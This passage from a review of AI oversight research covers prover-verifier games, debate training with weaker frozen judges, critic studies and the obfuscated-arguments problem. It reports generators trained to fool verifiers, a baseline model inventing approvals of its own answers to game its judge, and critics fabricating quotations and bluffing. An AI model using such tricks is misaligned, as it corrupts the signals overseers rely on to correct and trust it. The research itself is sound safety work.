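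The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but its instructions included that answer and told the translator to end with it, so the high accuracy in the third row is close to guaranteed. The ordinary game may also have done badly for reasons other than the tax. Its generator wrote the proof without any preliminary working, which Kim and Lee mention as a possible cause.

It is still unclear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator needed more updates to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test the translations on people. In their sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translation from round 8 shows 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives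 the answer, 168, without adding the 42. The sneaky translation from the same round shows the same calculation and gives 126 as the answer. A reader who trusted the written steps would have more reason to accept the sneaky translation.

The reward also gives the translator a questionable incentive when the solver is wrong. In theory, the translator should then make the wrong answer as convincing as possible and rely on the verifier to reject it. Kim and Lee's practical reward instead penalises both convincing and unconvincing translations of a wrong answer, but the unconvincing ones more. With four translations per problem, the penalty is at most about 1.7 for a convincing translation and always 2 for an unconvincing one.

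### How a deceiver differs from a critic

Unlike a critic, which looks for flaws in the generator's answer, the sneaky generator submits a false answer to fool the verifier, and nobody has to identify the flaw. In the Marie Curie example, it would write a plausible biography that gives her birthplace as Kraków, and the verifier would learn to score such biographies low. The reader gets a score from the verifier but no explanation to check.

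Comparing a sneaky solution's final answer with the known one removes one difficulty of refutation, because even an error that no critic could locate becomes a training example. The verifier still has to be capable of learning from it. Some critics trained by self-play, covered in a later section, use the sneaky role to generate difficult errors.

Deliberate errors may differ from accidental ones, so a verifier that resists deception could still miss ordinary mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by mixing equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the helpful role and having the verifier pick the best. The verifier picked a correct solution more often in later rounds. Since the solutions also changed between rounds, some of the improvement may come from clearer solutions rather than a better verifier.

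The game also trains a generator to deceive. In the version with two roles, the helpful and sneaky models share parameters. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training models to mislead a verifier could also make them better at manipulating people.

### Where the known answers enter

The game uses known answers at nearly every step, and nobody's approval affects the labels they provide. These answers determine which solutions the verifier should accept, whether the helpful role has succeeded, and whether a sneaky solution is wrong. In the decoupled version, they are also used to train the solver and to specify which answer the sneaky translator should avoid.

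If human raters supplied the labels instead, a false answer that they believed would count as correct. The helpful role would earn reward for it, and the verifier would learn to accept it. The sneaky role would earn nothing for exposing the problem, because the labels would mark its solution correct. The game's signal is therefore independent of human approval only where the answers are already known.

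Even there, a solution like the library example counts as correct despite its missing step, because the labels cover only the final answer.

If the answers are known, a developer who only wants accuracy would do better to train on them directly, since the legibility tax makes the game's generator less accurate. The game is useful if its verifier, or the generator's skill at writing checkable solutions, carries over to problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped for this transfer but trained on a single data set and did not test for it.

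More recent models can resist some deception without being trained in a prover-verifier game. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 acted as verifier without special training. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%), and in 18 (9.1%) when Sonnet was also instructed to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model. Sonnet was following instructions and had not been trained against Haiku, so a generator with that training might succeed more often.

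## Debate training with a weaker, frozen judge

Prover-verifier games need known answers to teach the verifier which solutions to reject. Debate tries to do without them. The judge is never given the correct answer, and training relies on an opponent to point out what the judge would miss.

### The debate game

The original game in *AI safety via debate* is zero-sum. Two models argue in turns, and the judge picks the one that said the most useful true thing. Both may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either model to defend a falsehood.

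Suppose two models debate where to go on vacation, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the judge prefers Bali again. The debate ends when neither model can change the judge's mind with another statement. The models follow a single chain of objections and replies rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and weather, and a model that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

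A single chain can be enough to check a very large claim. Suppose a model claims that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. It must then state how many lie in each half of the range. If its two numbers add up to 173, at least one is wrong, and the opponent names a half with an error. The model then splits that half the same way, and after ten rounds the two sides disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Doubling the range adds only one round.

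Complexity theory has a general version of this argument. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long that takes. Without the debaters, the judge could settle only the problems in P, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class. Irving, Christiano and Amodei present this as an analogy, since no trained model plays perfectly.

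Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, trained in advance and then frozen, that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% and the honest player's win rate was 85.2%.

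These figures depend on the liar having to name its false digit in advance. When it didn't have to, and any wrong verdict counted as a win, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The successful lies were concentrated among a few digits (the liar could pass off a 4 as a 9, for example), so the fixed judge had predictable weaknesses. The player who moved second also had an advantage.

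The players in this experiment found their moves by search rather than learning them. Later researchers trained language models to debate. For example, Arnesen, Rein and Michael used two-choice questions about stories in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied whether debate prevents reward hacking in work from August 2026 that is closer to current training practice.

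### One model in two roles

The generator solves competition-style mathematics problems, and the critic writes a short critique of each solution. The judge's eight votes determine the generator's reward, r, and the critic receives 1 − r. Unlike in the original game, only the generator proposes an answer. The critic always earns more when the judge rejects the solution, even if it is correct.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acts as both generator and critic. It reasons privately before writing the text that the judge sees. Each training batch is about half solutions and half critiques, and both update the same parameters. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stay fixed. Working alone, it solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The setup imitates a developer using last year's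 model to train this year's, a practice that Kenton and colleagues expect to become common.

Every problem had a known answer, but the researchers used these answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run where the answers supplied the reward. The baseline was a second comparison run with the judge but no critic, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the "RLAIF" in the paper's title.

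The researchers also restrained the critic by instructing it, by default, to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and objecting only to errors that change the final answer. They limited its critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized it more the further it went over.

### Measuring the judge with the Matthews coefficient

A rising reward can mean that the solutions are improving or that the judge is getting worse. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers throughout training, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

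MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the number of correct answers it rejects, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP the number of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

The following made-up example has 100 answers, of which 70 are correct.

| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | Share accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
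|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 72% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the generator | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 96% | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 10 | 60 | 1 | 29 | 11% | 39% | 0.16 |

For the first row, the calculation is (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) = 1,260 / 2,058 = 0.61.

In the second row, the generator earns far more reward for answers that are no better than before. The judge's accuracy of 72% hardly reveals the problem, because a judge that accepted every answer would get 70%. In the third row, the critic has persuaded the judge to reject almost every answer. MCC falls sharply in both cases, so Kenton and colleagues use its decline during training as their measure of reward hacking.

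The coefficient also depends slightly on the share of answers that are correct. If that share rose from 70% to 75% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its MCC would fall from 0.61 to 0.60. This drop is too small to matter for the changes in accuracy in this study.

### A higher peak and a slower decline

The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on the validation problems.

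| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

If training on known answers marks the best achievable result, adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This percentage is quite uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. The figure for known answers comes from a single training run. If its true peak were at the lower end of the interval, the critic would have closed about 66% of the gap.

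Kenton and colleagues also estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent, although they tend to be right or wrong together. It also pools only three baseline runs and four debate runs, so there are few independent repetitions of the training.

The researchers consider the two-point gain less important than what happened after the peak. The baseline's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With the critic, accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps and stayed there, and the MCC held up for much longer. On a task without known answers, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, so they could reach the baseline's 72.6% only by luck, whereas the debate result doesn't depend on stopping at the right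 time.

Some of the stability may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train solution writing, and they did not publish a baseline with the same schedule. Still, a slower pace is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The generator trained with debate had passed the baseline's peak accuracy by the time it levelled off, and its accuracy did not decline over the remaining 60% of training.

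### How the baseline fooled the judge

The baseline generator learned to add commentary, in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, that approved its own solution. The commentary appeared in about 90% of its answers after 30% of training, and in nearly all by 60%. The generator also used an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts, and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the generator's steps.

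In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 is typed first in the afternoon, so it counted only which of the first seven letters could remain and got 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. The generator followed its wrong answer with a long series of invented approvals, and the judge accepted the answer.

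With a critic in training, the generator did not develop this self-approving commentary, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic also caught an error in a problem that asked the generator to minimise a product under a constraint. The generator found a lower bound for one of the quantities, assumed that the quantity could reach it, and got an answer of about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the error was easy to miss. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that no valid numbers reach the bound. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed this and rejected the solution.

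The baseline's tricks were probably easy to learn because they worked on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the generator rewarded using known answers did much better on those problems than on new ones, which is a sign that it had partly memorised them. The gap was much smaller when the judge provided the reward. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific. This agrees with the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a wrong answer spread when the validator accepted it on every problem.

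### Weaker judges and misaligned instructions

To test how well debate works with a larger gap in ability, the researchers weakened the judge. They removed its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem unaided. They compared the baseline with debate, both with and without a rebuttal from the generator.

The judge's MCC declined least with the rebuttal, more with only a critique, and most without a critic. The generator's accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it came close to the level reached under the standard judge with a single critique. In that comparison, the weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, the rebuttal had not helped.

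In one of these debates, the generator had correctly solved a problem about exponents, and the critic vaguely told the judge to look closely at a derivative. The generator replied that the derivative was standard and restated why it was correct, and the judge accepted the solution. Late in training, the generator's rebuttals often contained bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

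In a separate test, the researchers gave the models misaligned instructions, telling the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. In one early solution, it found no valid number but answered 1,024 anyway. The judge found that the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2, although the problem required the rounded values to differ. The generator's visible text sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong.

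With the standard judge, training undid the effect of the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the usual peak both with and without a critic. Apparently, the model could win the judge's votes more easily with a correct solution than with a convincing wrong one. Debate was again less prone to hacking than the baseline.

In another run with the weakened judge, the critic too was told to mislead. It invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. One likely reason is that its reward already favoured attacks on correct solutions, so when a solution was correct, the instruction and the reward encouraged the same behaviour. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the generator's accuracy improved about as much as in ordinary debate.

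Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction is easier to remove than a tendency a model acquired in earlier training.

### Did the critic have to keep learning?

In self-play, the win rate can stay steady even as both players improve. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched versions of the generator and the critic from points in training 5% of the run apart. If a later generator does better than an earlier one against the same critic, the generator has improved. By this test, the generator improved for about the first 40% of training, and the critic for roughly the first 25%.

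Kenton and colleagues also tested for a problem that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had anticipated. Once both players are honest, they could lose the ability to expose lies, and one could then benefit from lying again. They saw no clear cycle of this kind. But they compared only neighbouring versions, so the test cannot show whether a late critic would still catch the errors of a much earlier generator.

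In preliminary experiments, the researchers also used frozen outside models, accessed through an API, as critics. The generators did no better than the baseline, and some did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train together with the generator.

The evidence for this is thin. No figures were published for the runs, and besides being frozen, the outside critics were separate models from the usual critic and had never been trained to persuade this judge. *RLAC* offers a cleaner comparison, because its frozen and co-trained critics started as the same model and used the same validator.

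Two simpler remedies without a critic also failed. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, on the theory that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. Hacking got worse, because the judge's choice depended on more than correctness. In the other, the generator had to write short, numbered steps to make checking easier. The generator's accuracy peaked below the baseline's and later fell more steeply.

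### How the critic exploited the judge

Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques. The judge favoured longer text, so the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. In the notation used for raters, the critic had raised f, the judge's rate of false rejections, almost to d, so the generator had hardly any reason to be accurate.

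The critic also benefits from moving second, as in the digit experiment. It can tailor its objection to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that withstands any objection. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem, in which the critic misled the judge although accuracy still rose.

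Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced enough for the generator to learn. At 150 words, the critic still used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but the generator's accuracy remained stable. However, some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a correct critic may lose the judge's vote if it has to leave out the explanation.

The instruction to be an honest broker had no lasting effect. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution. This happened because the critic gets nothing if it confirms a correct solution and all eight judge votes go to the generator, but gets 0.125 if it wins one vote by complaining that the problem does not say whether the numbers are real or complex.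 Such quibbles seldom won a majority, but a share of the votes was enough to make them more common.

In one late example, the generator correctly found the two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. It also checked the case where the first term is zero. The critic called this check contradictory and declared the solution wrong. The standard judge went through the derivation and dismissed the objection.

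Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes, not the mathematics. The game had no check for invented quotations, though a program could have caught them by searching the solution, much as *RLAC*'s validator confirms that a disputed claim is in the text.

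Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle, because its statements never reach a user. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. A false objection can still do harm during training if it lowers the generator's reward for a correct answer. The researchers found the shouting and bluffing discouraging, and they list this behaviour among the main problems to solve.

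### Training the critic on true labels

The critic's reward levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic lacked the ability to find errors. They froze the generator and trained the critic with known answers in two ways.

In the first version, the critic earned reward for accurately classifying each solution as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the second, it earned reward only if it led the frozen judge to the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones. Its reward in this version rose slowly.

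Recognising an error was therefore easier for the critic than convincing the judge of it. Saunders and colleagues found a related gap in 2022, when their models were better at recognising flawed summaries than at stating the flaws. Here, though, the difficulty may lie with the judge. Its votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or it may have changed its initial verdict too rarely. The researchers did not investigate which.

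This matters for the main experiment because a critic that knows the truth but can't convey it has more to gain from tricks. It also suggests that giving the critic known answers would not easily solve the problem, even where they are available. The comparison is limited because the two versions reward different things, so their learning curves can't be compared directly, and because the critic in ordinary debate only has to attack.

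### Only mathematics so far

The greatest limitation is that all the experiments used mathematics, where a judge can often check a disputed step for itself, as it did with the minimisation problem. It cannot check in the same way whether a summary is fair or a research plan is promising, so it may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. Developers most need an AI judge for tasks like these because the answers are not known.

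Even within mathematics, the judge ruled only on the final answer. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so finding a flaw does not prove the answer wrong, and the judge may still have to solve the problem itself. This removes much of the benefit of the prime-number debate, where the judge needed to check only one small claim. For the same reason, the accuracy figures do not show whether the reasoning became more truthful.

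The judge and the generator were related models with similar training. A person supervising a much more capable system, or an older model supervising one from a different family, might make different mistakes. Kenton and colleagues do not know which of the baseline's tricks the critic prevented, or why accuracy was lower than with known answers. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside support, since adding a critic reduced overfitting to the judge on ten programming problems without any training.

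Debate also took more steps to reach its peak. Because the two roles share parameters, learning one can interfere with learning the other. Separate models would avoid this interference but would need twice the memory.

For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues propose measuring the results with a stronger model that plays no part in training. That model might still be fooled, since the generator in the study by Liu and colleagues also fooled GPT-4.1, which had not taken part in training.

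The method also needs two players that compete. Kenton and colleagues note that already misaligned models could cooperate to deceive the judge, even in a zero-sum game. They intend debate for models that do not yet collude, and expect the competing rewards to keep them from starting.

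## When a critic's objections inform the judge and when they mislead

In debate training, the generator and the critic change together. If the judge's verdicts improve, the objections may have become better, or the answers may have become easier to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) avoids this ambiguity. It trains no models and compares how well judges assess the same answers with and without a critic.

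### Five pairings of debater and judge

In each pairing, a stronger model was both the generator and the critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. Three pairings were tested on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. The other two were tested on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge always saw the whole problem and answer, whereas in many earlier debate experiments the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read.

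In the baseline, open consultancy, the generator answers the problem and then argues for its answer unopposed. In the debate version, the critic first decides whether it agrees with the answer, and then both models give two rounds of speeches.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1. Using the same four counts as the Matthews coefficient, it is the average of

F1 for right answers = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

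F1 for wrong answers = 2·TN / (2·TN + FP + FN)

In the previous section's made-up example, the judge scores 0.89 and 0.72 before training, an average of 0.81. After the generator has fooled it, the scores are 0.83 and 0.18, an average of 0.50, although the judge's accuracy is still 72%.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on three pairings and had no measurable effect on the other two. One of the three gains fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler instruction, so Elasky and colleagues report a range of 7 to 16. The last three columns of the table come from a reduced comparison, in which the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's first statement.

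| Debater / judge | Task | Macro-F1, debate vs consultancy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in d − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Programs | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | Programs | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
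| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Programs | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Here d and f are the shares of wrong and right answers, respectively, that the judge rejects. Their difference is a useful check on macro-F1, which can rise just because a judge accepts fewer answers. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has a macro-F1 of 0.41 and one that flips a coin has 0.48, although d equals f for both. The gains on the three successful pairings are too large and too consistent to be explained by this effect.

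The researchers report that, compared with full consultancy, debate cut endorsements of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points on these pairings, while rejections of correct answers stayed about level. These figures are probably shares of all verdicts, not just of verdicts on wrong answers, because F1 for wrong answers rose by 21 to 25 points, and a 10-point drop in endorsements among the wrong answers alone could have raised it by at most about 18.

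Opus 4.5 was the exception in the reduced comparison. Without a critic, it rejected many right answers to puzzles it could seldom solve itself, and the critic mostly led it to accept them. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful endorsements the more serious error for training because they reinforce flawed reasoning in a generator, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. But the incentive for accuracy depends on d − f, so a wrongful rejection weakens it just as much.

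### A critic that knows more and a judge that checks

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic's objections inform the judge rather than mislead it when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer. The judge must also check the objections instead of accepting and summarising them.

A critic can be better at checking answers than at producing them and still not help the judge. The debaters solved 60 to 74% of the problems and scored 76 to 91% when assessing answers, and this gap was also large in the two pairings where debate failed. In those pairings the critic had almost nothing to add, since its macro-F1 was slightly below the judge's for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points above it for the smaller Qwen pair.

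The researchers reviewed transcripts that ended in a correct verdict to see how the judges used the objections. In the three successful pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For the smaller Qwen judge, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful even when the overall quality of its verdicts hardly changes.

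The evidence for the condition is limited. Both parts of the condition failed on the same two pairings, so the study cannot show that each is necessary. Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis supported by five cases. The null results also do not rule out a benefit of up to about 3 to 5 points.

On the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. The judge could have achieved this by checking every objection competently or by simply adopting the critic's verdict. The difference may not matter much at test time, but it matters in training because a judge that copies the critic would also accept its false objections. The critics in this study received no reward for disagreeing, so their good influence on the judge is only weak evidence about critics trained under the rule that gives them a reward of 1 − r.

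The critic helps a stronger judge less. The researchers reran the first pairing with a larger judge and with the simpler instruction, and measured debate's advantage over consultancy each time.

| Judge | Original instruction | Simpler instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | +3.3 | +1.9 |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Debate's score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four versions, and the gap closed because the judge's score without a critic rose. The original instruction told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and construct its own test, which apparently hurt the smaller judge's performance. In a sample of debates where that judge turned against a right answer that both debaters accepted, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. The 7.3 points are therefore the fairer estimate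 for that judge. For gpt-oss, the simpler instruction lowered most of the scores, so no instruction suits every judge.

The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit. On the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether or not it saw the later speeches. Kenton and colleagues found rebuttals useful in training with a weakened judge. These results cannot rule out that benefit, because they measure test-time verdicts on speeches from untrained debaters. More one-sided argument could not replace the critic. When the researchers gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems, the larger Qwen pair gained 2.1 points, within the margin of error, and the smaller pair lost 5.6.

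Faulty labels can make debate look worse than it is. In earlier experiments by the same team on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, judges endorsed 90% of the programs that failed the tests after seeing a debate, and 30% after seeing only the program. Many of the tests turned out to be faulty. One task asked for a series of dates from a range that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but its test was written to accept only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. A generator or critic trained on such labels would learn the mistakes in the tests.

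### People as judges

Human judges may benefit from debate where AI judges do not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They asked which of two statements a judge believed, then asked again after showing the judge a debate in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one.

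People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a conversation with a single adviser who might be defending either side, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that decline could be due to chance.

The human judges had the most to learn from the debaters, which is consistent with the idea that a critic must know more than the judge. But Elasky and colleagues caution that their condition does not apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides, where one debater always argues for a falsehood. People who choose correctly between two statements 58% of the time would also still give a very noisy reward. And the experiment involved no training, so the debaters could not learn which arguments persuade people.

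### When training rewards the objections

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on stories that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such improvement. The experiment did not separate the effect of better quotations from that of better refutations. It also measured only the judge's choice between two given answers, not whether a generator learned to write more accurate ones.

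Wells, Velja and colleagues measured the generator's accuracy directly in their 2026 experiments on competition mathematics. The generator and the critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In one version of the game, the critic replied once to the generator's solution. In a longer version, the generator answered the critique and the critic gave a final reply. Both versions raised accuracy more than training against the judge alone, but less than training on known answers.

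In the longer version, however, the judge became much worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions after about 50 updates. The critic had learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate in harsh, general terms. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then attack it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer respond.

Accuracy kept rising while the judge's verdicts deteriorated because right solutions still received more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge rejects 95% of wrong solutions (d) and the critic misleads it into rejecting 80% of right ones (f), a wrong solution receives an average reward of 0.05 and a right one 0.20. The generator loses most of its debates, but each update compares a solution's reward with the average, so right solutions still become more likely. The incentive to produce right solutions vanishes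 only when f reaches d, which nearly happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

Misleading objections still do harm by narrowing the difference between the average rewards. When that difference is smaller, noise in the judge's votes can hide it more easily, and a generator gains more from learning to please the judge in some other way. Wells and colleagues reported a single random seed for these runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

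Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate protected the judge for much longer, attribute the difference to the difficulty of the problems. They say the model that Wells and colleagues started with could already solve most of the problems and judge them well. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

The share of correct solutions could change what the critic learns. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most 10% of debates, so almost all of the possible reward comes from false objections. If 60% are right, such a critic can win up to 40%, and its attempts to get better at finding errors are more likely to be rewarded.

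The judge's strength also matters. When Wells and colleagues replaced Llama with a judge as strong as the debaters, false rejections rose more slowly and by less. Kenton and colleagues saw the reverse when they weakened their judge, because the critic then turned to bluffing. A weak judge can't work through a disputed step as a strong one can, so it has to rely mostly on the critique's tone and confidence.

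The rules also gave the critics different opportunities. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words and gave the generator the last word in their longer game, while Wells and colleagues gave it to the critic in theirs. The two studies also used different models and training algorithms, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these differences was decisive.

In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported experiments with small models in which weaker judges and longer debates slowed improvement during training.

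### Selecting good answers instead of training for them

Training runs are expensive and their results depend on many settings, so Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment imitated the pressure of training by selecting among samples. For each question, an untrained model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading each exchange, a judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

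Best-of-n selection draws n solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Rank the N solutions from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). Then

P(rank r wins) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no drawn solution ranks above r, and the second is the probability that they all rank below r. With N = 50 and n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With n = 10, the solution the judge scores highest has an 18% chance, so a larger n imitates a generator that has learned more about what the judge scores highly. The researchers could select critiques the same way, but for the lowest score, and vary the pressure on the generator and the critic separately.

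On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose when the judge also saw a critique. A critic also countered overfitting to the judge's score on formal mathematical proofs. The judge did well without a critique on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, where selecting by its score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points.

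Rebuttals helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. A control experiment gave the generator a larger reasoning budget, to check whether debate helped only because it used more text. Debate still helped more than the extra reasoning on programs and puzzles, but not on proofs, where the extra reasoning helped more.

Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable difference compared with using an ordinary critique from the untrained model. This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who concluded that the critic must train with the generator. It also challenges any method that relies on an opponent that keeps improving.

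The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because selection is limited to answers that the untrained model already produces. It cannot create a new style of deception that a frozen critic has not encountered, such as the invented approvals in the DeepMind baseline. It also treats each question separately, so it cannot favour a trick that works on all of them. A critic would most need to adapt to new deceptions and general tricks like these. The study was also small, with 28 questions in the main experiments, and its estimates became noisier with stricter selection of critiques. Gould and colleagues conclude that they cannot say whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

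The researchers turned off the critics' private reasoning to save money, so a critic often announced several flaws and withdrew them before it reached a real one. By then the judge had good reason to doubt the critic, which can make even a correct objection fail.

### Errors that nobody can locate

In the cases so far, a better critic or a more careful check could in principle have kept the judge from being misled. The obfuscated-arguments problem is harder, because even an honest and capable critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. They had repaired several weaknesses in the rules, but dishonest debaters could often still build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate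 Update*, an audio version of their post.

The prime-counting debate of the previous section can go wrong if one detail changes. There, the honest player could count the primes in each half of the range and so always knew which half to challenge. Suppose instead that a dishonest player multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and claims that the product is prime. Fast mathematical tests show that the claim is false, but they do not reveal a divisor. The judge understands only division, so it needs to see a divisor.

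The dishonest player splits the claim into two, that no number in the lower half of the possible range is a divisor and that none in the upper half is. The honest player knows that one of these claims is false but not which. It faces the same choice at each further split, and reaching a single number takes about a thousand splits. Because it can only guess, the honest player will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim and lose. The dishonest player doesn't need to know the divisors either, since it only has to keep splitting.

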